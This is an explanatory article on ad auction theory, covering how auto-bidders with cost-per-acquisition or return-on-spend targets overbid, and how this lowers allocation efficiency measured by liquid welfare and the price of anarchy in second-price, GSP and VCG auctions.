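# Allocation efficiency in auctions when bidders distort their bids to meet KPI targets

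## Ad auctions, KPI targets and the measure of efficiency

Online platforms sell most of their advertising space by auction, one ad view at a time. While a page or search result loads, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to appear on it. Advertisers usually leave the bidding to an auto-bidder, which is software that turns a goal and a few limits into a bid for each auction. A typical instruction is to win as many sales as possible while keeping the average cost per sale at a figure the advertiser has chosen, called a key performance indicator (KPI) target.

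Economists judge an auction partly by its allocation efficiency, meaning whether each item goes to the bidder who values it most. The usual ad auctions have good efficiency properties when every bidder tries to maximize profit. But a bidder trying to meet an average target can use the savings from a cheap win to overpay for another ad slot, and may take that slot from an advertiser who values it more. Since 2019, researchers have studied how much value is lost this way and which auction rules limit the loss, with much of the work done by people at Google.

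### The item, its value and the bidder

An ad view is valuable to an advertiser because it may lead to a conversion, meaning a sale, a sign-up or another action the advertiser wants. The view's value is the predicted probability of a conversion multiplied by the conversion's value. If 2% of viewers click, 5% of those who click buy, and a purchase is worth $10, then a click is worth 50 cents and a view is worth 1 cent. Machine-learning models predict these percentages separately for each auction, so an advertiser can value two views of the same page quite differently.

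The auto-bidder may belong to the platform that runs the auction or to a third party (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). Google, for example, lets advertisers give its software a Target CPA, for cost per acquisition (Google also writes "cost per action"). An advertiser who sets a target of $10 gets as many conversions as the software can find at an average of $10 each, with some costing more and some less, according to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*. Advertisers whose sales differ in size can instead set a Target ROAS, for return on ad spend. In the example in Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, an online shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for every $1 of advertising sets a target of 500%.

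### Four auction rules

Under the two simplest auction rules for a single slot, the highest bidder wins, and only the price differs. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction, it pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $10 and $4, the winner pays $10 under the first rule and $4 under the second.

The second-price auction is truthful, meaning that a profit-seeking bidder does best by bidding its value, whatever the others bid. Its bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays. Bidding above value adds wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding below value loses auctions the bidder could have won at a profit. In a first-price auction, a bidder that wins by bidding its value makes no profit, so a profit-seeking bidder bids less. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google nevertheless moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions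 in 2019, and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020.

A search page usually has several slots, and the higher ones draw more clicks. Two rules extend the second-price idea to this case. Both give the highest bidder the top slot, the next-highest bidder the second slot, and so on. In a generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each winner pays the next bid below its own for each click. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, write that Google Search and Microsoft Bing use GSP and Facebook uses VCG.

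Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, calculate the payments in a small example under both pricing rules. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and each bids its value.

| Slot | Clicks per hour | Winner's value per click | Payment under GSP | Payment under VCG |
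|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | $10 | $800 | $600 |
| Lower | 100 | $4 | $200 | $200 |

In the GSP column, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click, so the first pays $4 for each of 200 clicks and the second pays $2 for each of 100. In the VCG column, each advertiser pays the value that the others lose because of its presence. Without the first advertiser, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third would take the lower slot and gain 100 clicks worth $2 each, so the first pays $400 plus $200, or $600. The second advertiser pays $200 because it only keeps the third off the page, where the third would have gained 100 clicks worth $2 each.

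If bids are the same, every advertiser pays at least as much under GSP as under VCG. The larger difference is that GSP, unlike VCG, is not truthful when there are two or more slots. Edelman and colleagues show this by raising the lower slot's clicks in their example from 100 to 199. If everyone bids its value, the first advertiser makes ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200. If it instead bids $3 and drops to the lower slot, it makes ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592. Bidding below value is called shading.

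Google ranked ads by their bids multiplied by a quality score, which was based on how likely people were to click the ad and on other factors. Theorists mostly treat such scores as part of the bids and values, and Edelman and colleagues find that this leaves their analysis largely unchanged.

### What the bidder wants

Write vⱼ for a bidder's value for auction j, xⱼ for its chance of winning that auction, and pⱼ for its payment there. A profit maximiser chooses its bids to make Σⱼ (xⱼvⱼ − pⱼ) as large as possible. (Many papers say "utility maximiser" or "quasi-linear bidder" instead.) A value maximiser makes Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ as large as possible, and payment matters to it only through limits:

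- Budget constraint: Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ B
- Return-on-spend (RoS) constraint: Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ Σⱼ pⱼ

Here B is the most the bidder may spend, and τ is the minimum ratio of its total value to its total payment. Some papers call the second limit a return on investment (ROI) constraint.

A value maximiser within both limits does not mind whether its wins cost $1 or $9. Aggarwal and colleagues give a practical reason for bidding this way. To maximise profit, an advertiser has to put a money value on its results, which can be difficult, whereas many advertisers know that they want clicks or conversions and know roughly what they can afford. The survey also describes bidders in between, who maximise value minus a fraction λ of the payment, with λ = 0 for the pure value maximiser and λ = 1 for the pure profit maximiser.

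Target CPA and target ROAS both become RoS constraints with τ = 1 once values are scaled by the target. For a target CPA of T, let qⱼ be the chance that winning auction j brings a conversion. An average cost of at most T means Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ T Σⱼ xⱼqⱼ, which is the RoS constraint with vⱼ = Tqⱼ. For a target ROAS of R, let sⱼ be the expected sales from winning auction j. The target requires Σⱼ xⱼsⱼ ≥ R Σⱼ pⱼ, which is the same constraint with vⱼ = sⱼ/R. A click with a 5% chance of a conversion has a scaled value of 50 cents under a $10 target CPA, as does a click with expected sales of $2.50 under a 500% target ROAS. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) sets the ratio to 1 without loss of generality and treats target CPA as a special case of target ROAS. A bidder's scaled value for an ad view is the highest price at which that view, bought alone,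 would still meet the target.

The constraint applies to the total, so a value maximiser can use what it saves on one item to overpay for another. Suppose it wins an item worth $10 for $4. It can then pay $8 for an item worth $3 and still meet its target, because the total value is $13 and the total payment is $12. Bidding above value in this way is called overbidding. A profit maximiser would refuse the second purchase, on which it would lose $5. If the $8 price came from a rival who valued the item at $8, the item has gone to the bidder who values it less. Shading also makes bids differ from values, but bidders shade to pay less and overbid to win more. In a truthful auction, the value maximiser's best plan is to multiply all its values by one number, the bid multiplier.

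Real products seem to follow this model closely for campaigns with a target and enough budget, but the match became looser in 2026 for campaigns short of budget. Until then, according to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, a campaign with a $10 target and a tight budget might achieve $5 per conversion. Google set 17 August 2026 as the date from which such a campaign would deliver closer to $10. If the campaign spends its full budget of $1,000, its conversions would fall from 200 towards 100, a change that a textbook value maximiser would never make. Google says the change is meant to make results more predictable when advertisers change their budgets. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* adds that the auction rules stay the same and that campaigns with budget to spare will behave as before.

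### Liquid welfare

When bidders maximise profit, efficiency is easy to measure by adding up what each bidder's winnings are worth to it and comparing the sum with the largest sum that any allocation could produce. Payments cancel out because the platform receives whatever the bidders pay.

This measure works poorly when bidders have limited budgets. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) describes a folklore result that no truthful auction for n bidders with budgets can guarantee more than 1/n of the largest possible sum, which is no better than giving the item to a random bidder for free. Suppose one divisible item is for sale and every bidder has a budget of $1. An auction that guarantees some fraction of the largest sum must give at least that fraction of the item to a bidder whose value is far above all the others. But any bidder with a large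 value could claim to be that bidder and pay at most $1 more, which is negligible compared with the item's value to it. A truthful auction must therefore give every bidder with a large value about the same fraction. If all n bidders have large values, their fractions cannot add up to more than one item, so the guaranteed fraction is at most about 1/n.

Earlier researchers had settled for Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. An outcome either meets that condition or fails it, so the condition can't measure the size of a loss. Dobzinski and Paes Leme instead proposed liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. Suppose one advertiser values an item at $1,000 but has only $10, and another values it at $50 and has $50. Giving the item to the first advertiser maximises the sum of values, but giving it to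 the second maximises liquid welfare, which is then $50 rather than $10. The liquid welfare of an allocation is also the most revenue that a seller who knew everything about the bidders could extract from it.

Auto-bidding research puts the KPI target into the same formula. With values scaled so that τ = 1, liquid welfare is

Σᵢ min{ Bᵢ, Σⱼ xᵢⱼvᵢⱼ }

where i runs over the bidders. Without budgets, this is just the sum of the scaled values. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) has it in a form that is easier to picture, in which each expected conversion counts at the advertiser's own target CPA. A newsletter sign-up at a $2 target adds $2 and a mortgage application at a $200 target adds $200. Nobody could add the two together otherwise.

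*Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) stresses that liquid welfare depends on who wins what, not on what anyone pays. If every bidder keeps to its budget and target, none pays more than it contributes to liquid welfare, so revenue can't exceed liquid welfare. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that the two are equal when every bidder has reached the limit set by its budget or its target. Value maximisers often reach one of these limits, because they keep buying while they have slack and there is more to win. The literature therefore gives much more attention to liquid welfare than to revenue.

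When an allocation is random, it matters whether values are capped at the budget before or after taking the expectation. If a bidder with a $10 budget has an even chance of winning an item worth $20, its expected value is $10, and capping that at the budget changes nothing. Capping each outcome first would give only $5. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) follows several earlier papers in capping the expected value, and compares auctions with the best allocation, which may also be random.

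The caps in liquid welfare come from numbers that advertisers enter, so most of this research treats a stated target as the advertiser's true willingness to pay. An advertiser who would pay $15 for a sale but enters $10 counts at $10. Some targets are not attempts to state willingness to pay. Google recommends a target CPA based on what the campaign's conversions cost over the previous 30 days, and an advertiser who accepts the suggestion has in effect entered a past market price. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) model advertisers who have their own preferences and choose what to tell the auto-bidder, and they base liquid welfare on the preferences. They note that earlier work on the efficiency of auto-bidding took the constraints as given. Researchers have since studied whether advertisers gain by misstating a target.

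Dobzinski and Paes Leme would not use liquid welfare to allocate hospital beds, because favouring people with money there would be morally repugnant. They find it fairly natural in advertising, where bidders with money keep the market going. The formula does not include the people who see the ads.

### The price of anarchy

An auction's outcome depends on the bids, and researchers mostly study equilibria, in which no bidder can do better by changing only its own bids. For a given set of bidders and values, divide the best possible liquid welfare by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of anarchy of an auction rule is the largest value this ratio can take across all sets of bidders and values. A price of anarchy of 1 means no loss, 4/3 means that the worst equilibrium loses a quarter of the best possible liquid welfare, and 2 means that it loses half. The price of anarchy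 limits the worst-case loss but doesn't estimate the usual one, so an auction with a price of anarchy of 2 could lose almost nothing in most real markets.

Some papers use the inverse ratio. Deng and colleagues divide the achieved liquid welfare by the maximum possible, so their ratio of 1/2 corresponds to a price of anarchy of 2.

Papers also differ in the bids they allow. Many assume uniform bidding, where a bidder uses the same multiplier in every auction. Others assume only that bids are undominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) assumes that a bidder in a second-price auction never bids below its scaled value. A winner never pays more than its bid, so a value maximiser that bids below value everywhere has slack in its target and, if its budget allows,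 can raise its bids at no risk. Deng and colleagues do not assume equilibrium, because values keep changing in practice and auto-bidders usually do not converge. Their guarantees cover any uniform bids that respect the limits and are undominated.

The price of anarchy can depend on such assumptions. For GSP auctions, Dütting and colleagues put it at 2 when bidders bid uniformly, using the same multiplier in every auction. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it has no upper bound when bidders may vary the multiplier from one auction to the next.

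## Why second-price and GSP auctions were thought efficient (to 2018)

The case for the second-price auction rests on an argument William Vickrey published in 1961. A winner's bid does not affect the price it pays, so a bidder that maximises profit does best by bidding its value, whatever its rivals bid. If every bidder does so, the item goes to the one that values it most.

A first-price auction does not guarantee an efficient allocation, because each bidder has to guess how far below its value it can bid and still win. If a bidder with a value of $10 bids $6 and a bidder with a value of $8 bids $7, the bidder with the lower value wins.

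Vickrey's argument applies to bidders that can decide their bid in each auction separately. A profit maximiser can do this because its total profit is the sum of its profits from the individual auctions. Budgets and KPI targets link the auctions, so a bidder with either one has to consider them jointly.

### Envy-free equilibria of GSP

Google introduced GSP in February 2002, when its competitor Overture was selling search ads by a first-price rule under which bids never settled. Edelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for two slots. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 advertiser bids $2.02 to stay above it, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and so on. The advertiser with the fastest bidding software gains. Under GSP, a winner saves nothing by lowering its bid to a cent above a rival's.

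GSP still isn't truthful for profit maximisers, because an advertiser that loses the top slot gets the next one at a lower price. That is why the $10 advertiser gains by bidding below its value when the two slots draw 200 and 199 clicks.

Edelman and colleagues, and independently Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, looked for bids at which this kind of manoeuvring would stop. They assumed that advertisers had learned each other's values by bidding repeatedly. GSP has many equilibria under that assumption, so they kept only the envy-free ones, in which no advertiser would prefer another slot at the price its occupant pays. If slot s draws xₛ clicks at a price of pₛ each, and its occupant values a click at vₛ, the condition is

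(vₛ − pₛ)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − pₜ)xₜ for every other slot t.

Edelman and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that bids are unlikely to last if they leave an advertiser envious of the one above. The envious advertiser could raise its bid to just below that of the advertiser above, which would make the other pay more without changing its own payment. The other advertiser's best retaliation would be to bid slightly less than the envious one, but they would then swap places, which is what the envious advertiser wants.

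Varian proves efficiency by adding two inequalities: the condition for the advertiser in slot s and the same condition for the advertiser in slot t. The prices cancel, leaving (vₛ − vₜ)(xₛ − xₜ) ≥ 0, so the advertiser with the higher value has the slot with more clicks.

The example with 200 and 199 clicks shows that GSP can allocate slots efficiently without truthful bids. Suppose the $4 advertiser bids only $2.01 while the others bid $10 and $2. The $10 advertiser pays $402 for the top slot and makes $1,598, compared with $1,592 in the lower slot, so it prefers to stay. The $4 advertiser makes $398 in the lower slot and would make the same in the top slot at $2.01 a click, so it does not envy the top advertiser. The slots go in order of value, and the top advertiser would also pay $402 under VCG. Edelman and colleagues prove that GSP always has an envy-free equilibrium with the VCG positions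 and payments, and that every other envy-free equilibrium gives the platform at least as much revenue.

Varian compared the theory with prices in Google's ad auction and found that it described their basic properties reasonably well. The argument for selecting envy-free equilibria was at first informal. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, later derived envy-freeness from a formal stability condition, provided that all bidders in the population enter every auction and possible bids are spaced finely enough. The equilibrium with VCG payments does not always meet that condition.

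### How bad the other equilibria can be

An equilibrium with envy can be inefficient. Suppose two slots draw 200 and 100 clicks, and two advertisers value a click at $10 and $5. The $5 advertiser bids $5 and the $10 advertiser bids $0. The $5 advertiser gets the top slot and the $10 advertiser gets the lower one, both for free, so the $10 advertiser makes $1,000. To take the top slot, it would have to outbid $5 and pay $5 a click, which would also leave it with $1,000. Neither advertiser gains by moving. The clicks are worth $2,000 in total to the advertisers in this order, but would be worth $2,500, or 1.25 times as much, if the slots were swapped. The $10 advertiser envies its rival's price of zero for the top slot, but it cannot get that price by changing only its own bid.

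In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) put an upper limit on this ratio across all equilibria, envy-free or not. Their bidders have no budgets or targets, so they measure efficiency by the sum of values. Both 1.259 and 1.282 are cited as the paper's full-information result. The exact worst case for three advertisers and three slots is 1.259. The upper limit for any number of advertisers and slots is 1.282, but the paper gives no example that reaches it. The general worst case therefore lies between the two.

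| Setting | Price of anarchy of GSP for profit maximisers |
|---|---|
| Values known, fixed bids, two advertisers and two slots | exactly 1.25 |
| Values known, fixed bids, three advertisers and three slots | exactly 1.259 |
| Values known, fixed bids, any number | at most 1.282 |
| Values known, random bids or bidders still learning | at most 2.310 |
| Values and ad quality uncertain | at most 2.927 |

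A ratio of 1.282 means a loss of at most 22%. The limit of 2.927 is much weaker because it allows a loss of about two thirds, but it holds for any number of advertisers and any pattern of uncertainty, including correlated values.

A simpler argument of theirs gives a limit of 2 when values are known and bids are fixed. An advertiser below the slot it should have could take that slot by outbidding the occupant, whose bid is no higher than the occupant's own value. Since it chooses not to, the value it gets now must be at least its value for the right slot minus the occupant's value for that slot. Summed over all advertisers, this means the actual total value is at least the best possible total minus the actual total, so the actual total is at least half the best.

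The argument for uncertain values is based on what each advertiser would gain by bidding half its value. If that bid wins the slot the advertiser should have, or a better one, the advertiser makes a profit of at least half its value for the right slot. Otherwise, the occupant of the right slot has a value at least half as high as the advertiser's. Summing over advertisers gives a limit of 4, which Caragiannis and colleagues lower to 2.927 by varying the amount of shading at random and treating the top slot separately.

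These limits all assume that no bidder bids above value. Without that assumption, even the single-item second-price auction has very inefficient equilibria. If one bidder values the item at $10 and bids zero, while another values it at $1 and bids $20, neither can gain by changing its bid, and 90% of the value is lost. Caragiannis and colleagues exclude such cases because overbidding can lose a profit maximiser money and never increases its profit.

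### Budgets

Budgets gave researchers their first reason to doubt that a second-price bidder should bid its value. A profit maximiser with a budget of B chooses which auctions to win so as to maximise

Σⱼ xⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ) subject to Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B,

where pⱼ is now the price of winning auction j. Let μ be the budget's shadow price, meaning the extra profit that one more dollar of budget would bring. Spending a dollar then costs the bidder the dollar itself plus the profit μ that it could have earned elsewhere. An item is worth buying if vⱼ exceeds (1 + μ)pⱼ, and the bidder gets exactly those items by bidding

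vⱼ/(1 + μ)

in every auction. It shades all its bids by the same factor. If the budget is large enough, μ is zero and the bidder is back to bidding its value.

Suppose an advertiser has $10 to spend on three items worth $12, $9 and $10 to it, and the highest rival bids are $4, $6 and $8. Every item would bring a profit, but together they cost $18. Bidding three quarters of value, which corresponds to μ = 1/3, gives bids of $9, $6.75 and $7.50. The advertiser wins the first two items and spends exactly $10. The third goes to a rival who values it at $8, although it is worth $10 to the advertiser. (Finding the right factor while auctions are still arriving is a separate problem, known as budget pacing.)

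According to *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021), such shading can cause an unlimited loss in the sum of values. Because bidders have budgets, Dobzinski and Paes Leme replaced the sum of values with liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget.

On this measure, the third item correctly went to a rival, because the advertiser in the example had already won $21 of value and only $10 of it counts. The second item should have gone to a rival too. If the rivals bid their values and have no budget limits, liquid welfare is $18, and giving the second item to the rival who values it at $6 would raise the total to $24.

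For one indivisible item, a second-price auction that first caps each bidder's value at its budget maximises liquid welfare. This does not extend to a divisible item. A bidder with a budget of $1 who values the whole item at $2 reaches its budget with half of it. If it values the item at $4, a quarter is enough, so the best allocation may give it a smaller share than when its value was $2. A truthful auction cannot reduce a bidder's share when its bid rises, so no truthful auction always finds the best allocation. Dobzinski and Paes Leme show that none can guarantee a ratio better than 4/3, and they give two auctions that guarantee a ratio of 2. By 2026, *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* had given exact worst-case ratios for ordinary second-price and GSP auctions with budgeted bidders.

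### Targets that hold in every auction

In *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers*, Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) dropped the assumption, kept in the work on budgets, that advertisers want profit. They argue that many buyers treat money only as a limit. For example, an advertising agency on commission earns most by spending as much of the client's money as the client's conditions allow. They define a value maximiser as a buyer who chooses the most valuable outcome whose price does not exceed its value, and who considers price only to break ties. Under this definition, the buyer would pay $999 for something worth $1,000 rather than accept something worth $999 for free. They concede that this is implausible, but reply that such a choice rarely arises in an auction with well-separated outcomes.

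*GSP* (Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh, 2017) applies the model to search ads. An advertiser that requires a return of at least γ on its spending, so that (v − p)/p ≥ γ, will pay at most v/(1 + γ) for a click, where 1 + γ is the τ in the RoS constraint. If that limit applies in each auction separately, the GSP auction is truthful in the sense that the advertiser does best by bidding its limit.

The GSP price of a slot is the lowest bid that would keep it, so an advertiser that bids its limit gets a slot it can afford, and every higher slot would cost more than its limit. A lower slot would be cheaper, but it has fewer clicks, and a value maximiser will not give up clicks to save money. With slots of 200 and 199 clicks, the $10 advertiser that wanted profit preferred the lower slot at $2 a click, whereas a value maximiser pays $4 a click for the higher slot to get one more click.

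VCG is not truthful for these bidders. In the same example, the $4 advertiser could bid above $10 and take the top slot, and VCG would charge it only $408, or $2.04 a click, well within its limit. Under GSP the top slot would cost it $10 a click, more than its limit. So if advertisers are value maximisers with a separate limit in each auction, GSP ranks them by what they can pay and allocates the slots efficiently.

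Wilkens and colleagues also argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on advertisers being pure value maximisers, because a strict enough return requirement makes a profit maximiser behave like one. Suppose an advertiser can have clicks worth $1 or clicks worth $10, and requires value of at least twice its payment. It will pay at most $5 for the larger bundle, which leaves it a profit of at least $5, while the smaller bundle would earn it only $1 even if it were free. In general, no advertiser gains by misreporting if each slot has at most γ/(1 + γ) times the clicks of the slot above it, which is half when γ = 1, as in this example.

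They checked a less strict condition, which uses the actual rival bids, on more than 100,000 auctions for ads on Yahoo's homepage. With γ = 1, no bidder could have gained by misreporting in 80% of the auctions, and with γ close to 2, none could have in nearly all of them. But they had to assume γ, because the data contained bids and not the returns that advertisers required. Assuming γ = 1 is demanding, since it means every advertiser wants at least $2 of value for each $1 it spends.

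### Why averaging breaks the result

The weak point is the phrase "in each auction separately". To explain why advertisers are value maximisers, Wilkens and colleagues cite Google's and Yahoo's tools for hitting a target average cost, and they remark that every dashboard they have seen reports averages. Yet their model turns the average into a price limit for every click, even though an advertiser with an average target can pay more than the target in some auctions if it pays less in others.

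Suppose a shoe shop has scaled values of $10 for a click on a search for shoes and $3 for a click on a search for socks. Each search page has two slots, which get 200 and 100 clicks. On the shoe page, the next-highest bid is $4. On the sock page, a sock seller who values a click at $8 bids $8, and a third advertiser bids $2. The shop can bid either its values or three times its values.

| Shop's bids | Value of shoe clicks | Payment for shoe clicks | Value of sock clicks | Payment for sock clicks | Total value | Total payment |
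|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $3 | $2,000 | $800 | $300 | $200 | $2,300 | $1,000 |
| $30 and $9 | $2,000 | $800 | $600 | $1,600 | $2,600 | $2,400 |

If the limit applied to each auction, the shop would refuse to pay $8 for a sock click worth $3. But because its target is an average, it triples its bids, wins the top slot on both pages and still gets more in value than it pays. Bidding its scaled values is no longer its best strategy, so GSP is not truthful for it.

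The sock seller cannot take the slot back, because it would have to pay $9 a click, or $1,800 for clicks worth $1,600, and if it enters no other auctions it has no savings to cover the difference. The sock clicks are now worth $1,400 in total to the advertisers who get them, down from $1,900.

The same thing happens with one slot per page, where GSP is a second-price auction. The limits of 1.282 and 2.927 don't apply here, because they assume that bidders gain nothing by overbidding, and the shop gained 100 clicks by doing so.

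## How bidding to a target can lose half the value (2019)

The shoe shop gained by tripling its bids, but another multiplier might have worked even better. In *Autobidding with Constraints*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) derived the best bid for an advertiser with a target, then studied what happens when every advertiser bids that way in second-price auctions. They found that an equilibrium can lose almost half of the best possible liquid welfare, but never more than half.

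### The best bid

Suppose each auction sells one item, and hold the rival bids fixed. The price pⱼ of item j is then the highest rival bid, so the bidder only has to decide which items to buy. With values scaled so that τ = 1, it chooses each xⱼ between 0 and 1 to maximise

Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ

subject to

- Target: Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ ≤ Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ
- Budget: Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B

This is a linear program, because the objective and the limits are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, which puts a shadow price on each limit. Let a be the extra value the bidder could win if its target let it overspend by $1, and let b be the extra value it could win with $1 more of budget. The dual chooses a, b and a number δⱼ for each item, all at least zero, to minimise

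Σⱼ δⱼ + bB subject to δⱼ ≥ vⱼ + a(vⱼ − pⱼ) − bpⱼ for every item j.

The right-hand side of the condition is what item j is worth to the bidder once everything counts: the item's value, plus the effect on the target, minus the cost of the budget it uses up. The bidder should buy every item for which this sum is positive and no item for which it is negative. The sum is positive when pⱼ is below vⱼ(1 + a)/(a + b). In a second-price auction, a bidder wins exactly the items whose price is below its bid, so the best bid is

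value × (1 + a)/(a + b).

With a target and no budget limit, b is zero and the multiplier is 1 + 1/a. This is always above 1, so the bidder overbids in every auction. Suppose, for example, that four items are available at these prices:

| Value | Price | Price per $1 of value | Slack left after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $0.40 | $6 |
| $6 | $9 | $1.50 | $3 |
| $2 | $5 | $2.50 | $0 |
| $1 | $3 | $3.00 | none to pay for it |

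The bidder buys the first three items, which cost $18 and are worth $18. One more dollar of slack would let it buy half of the last item, and that half is worth 50 cents. So a is 0.5, and the formula gives a multiplier of 3. This is the highest multiplier at which the bidder does not outbid its rival for the last item. A profit maximiser would buy only the $10 item.

If a bidder can win everything it wants and still has slack, a is zero and its bids have no upper limit.

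A budget lowers the bids. The multiplier falls below 1 only when b exceeds 1, which means that another dollar of budget would bring in more than a dollar of value. This is true of the advertiser in the earlier example that had $10 to spend on three items. As a value maximiser, it has slack in its target, so a is zero. A budget price of b = 4/3 then gives bids at three quarters of value, the same as when it was a profit maximiser.

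The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues extends the formula to bidders who subtract a fraction λ of their payment from their value. This adds λ to the denominator, which gives the following multipliers:

| Limits | Value maximiser (λ = 0) | Profit maximiser (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1 + 1/a | 1 |
| Budget only | 1/b | 1/(1 + b) |
| Target and budget | (1 + a)/(a + b) | (1 + a)/(1 + a + b) |

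A target that only requires value to cover payment makes no difference to a profit maximiser without a budget, because such a bidder would never buy at a loss anyway.

The survey uses the symbol τ inconsistently, which matters for readers who use its formulas with an unscaled target. It defines τ as the least value the bidder must get per dollar spent, but its bidding formulas treat τ as the most the bidder may spend per dollar of value. Under the stated definition, which the RoS constraint above also uses, the multiplier for a value maximiser should be (1 + a/τ)/(a + b). The two versions are the same when τ = 1.

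### Why one multiplier is enough

The formula multiplies every value by the same number, and varying the multiplier would not help. A bidder that used a multiplier of 2 in one auction and 4 in another might pay $3.50 for a dollar of value in the second while refusing to pay $2.50 for a dollar of value in the first. Swapping the two purchases would bring the same value for a dollar less. A single multiplier is best because it buys the items with the lowest price per dollar of value until the bidder's slack or budget runs out.

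An ad view can't be split, so the last purchase may not fit the limits exactly. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta show that the formula comes within two ad views per limit of the best possible value, and breaks each limit by at most the same number of ad views. A campaign with a target and a budget has two limits, so the bound is four ad views, which hardly matters if the campaign enters thousands of auctions.

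They also prove that the formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful. When a page has several slots, the linear program picks the slot with the largest clicks × (bid − price per click). A truthful auction assigns the same slot, but GSP may not. In the example with slots of 200 and 199 clicks, a bidder who bids $10 under the formula should get the lower slot, but GSP puts the bidder in the top slot because that bid is the highest.

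Uniform bidding is also specific to targets and budgets. Some advertisers set a target CPA together with a maximum average cost per click, M. If c is the shadow price of that second limit, the best bid for a click becomes

(value × (1 + a) + cM)/(a + c),

which includes the same fixed amount for every click, however unlikely the click is to bring a sale. A cheap click lowers the average cost per click even if it never leads to a sale, so it is worth something to the bidder.

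The bidder cannot calculate a and b in advance, because they depend on rival bids it has not yet seen. According to the survey, auto-bidders estimate a and b from past data and keep correcting the estimates. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, a bidder raises its multiplier when it has spent less than its limits allow and lowers it when it has spent more.

### Two bidders and two items

The formula is good for an individual bidder but can be bad for bidders as a group. The simplest example comes from Deng and colleagues, with their arbitrarily small value replaced here by $0.10. Two bidders with targets and no budget limits compete in two second-price auctions.

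| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | $1 | $0.10 |
| Bidder 2's value | $0 | $1 |
| Bidder 1's bid (multiplier 11) | $11 | $1.10 |
| Bidder 2's bid (multiplier 1) | $0 | $1 |

Bidder 1 wins both items. It pays nothing for item 1 and $1 for item 2 and gets $1.10 of value, so it meets its target. Since it already wins everything, it cannot gain by changing its bids. Bidder 2 would have to pay $1.10 to win item 2, which is worth only $1 to it, and it has no savings from other auctions to cover the difference. The bids are therefore an equilibrium.

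Liquid welfare is $1.10. Giving item 2 to bidder 2 would raise it to $2, so the equilibrium loses 45% of the possible value. The loss grows as bidder 1's interest in item 2 shrinks. If bidder 1 values item 2 at $0.01, it can still win with a multiplier of 101, and welfare is $1.01 out of $2. In general, if the value is ε, any multiplier above 1/ε works and the equilibrium achieves

(1 + ε)/2

of the best possible welfare. This tends to one half as ε goes to zero, so the price of anarchy is at least 2. Adding more bidders or items is not necessary.

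Bidder 2 can't win the item back by bidding a little more, because bidder 1 could bid $50 for it and still pay only bidder 2's bid.

The same values also allow an efficient equilibrium. If bidder 1 bids its values and bidder 2 bids $2 for item 2, bidder 2 wins it for $0.10. Bidder 1 would have to pay $2 to win item 2, which is more than bidder 1's total value of $1.10. The platform earns $0.10 in this equilibrium, compared with $1 in the inefficient one.

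Whether the efficient equilibrium is realistic depends on what a bidder does with slack it can't use. Bidder 1 gets item 1 for free and has $1 of slack, so software that raises its bids whenever it has slack would bid above value. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, use a definition of equilibrium in which a bidder with slack must use the highest multiplier allowed. They prove for a nearly identical example that the bidder with slack always takes the other bidder's item. The same argument applies here if multipliers can go above 10. As long as bidder 1 loses item 2, it has slack and must bid its maximum, so bidder 2 would have to pay more than $1 to keep the item. The bad outcome is therefore the only equilibrium under this definition.

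### Why the loss stops at half

The proof that nothing worse can happen is short when bidders have targets but no budget limits. Assume that nobody bids below value. Let L be the liquid welfare that the auctions achieve, and P the total payment. Each item falls into one of two groups:

- **The bidder who values it most wins it.** The auction then gets the best possible value from the item. The best possible value of all items in this group is therefore at most L.
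- **Someone else wins it.** The bidder who values the item most has bid at least its value and lost, so the winner pays at least that value. The best possible value of all items in this group is therefore at most P.

Every bidder meets its target, so total payment cannot exceed total value, and P is at most L. Adding the two groups gives

best possible liquid welfare ≤ L + P ≤ 2L.

In the example, item 1 belongs to the first group and item 2 to the second. Item 2 is worth $1 to bidder 2, and bidder 1 pays $1 for it. Bidder 1 can afford this only because it has won $1 of value elsewhere for free.

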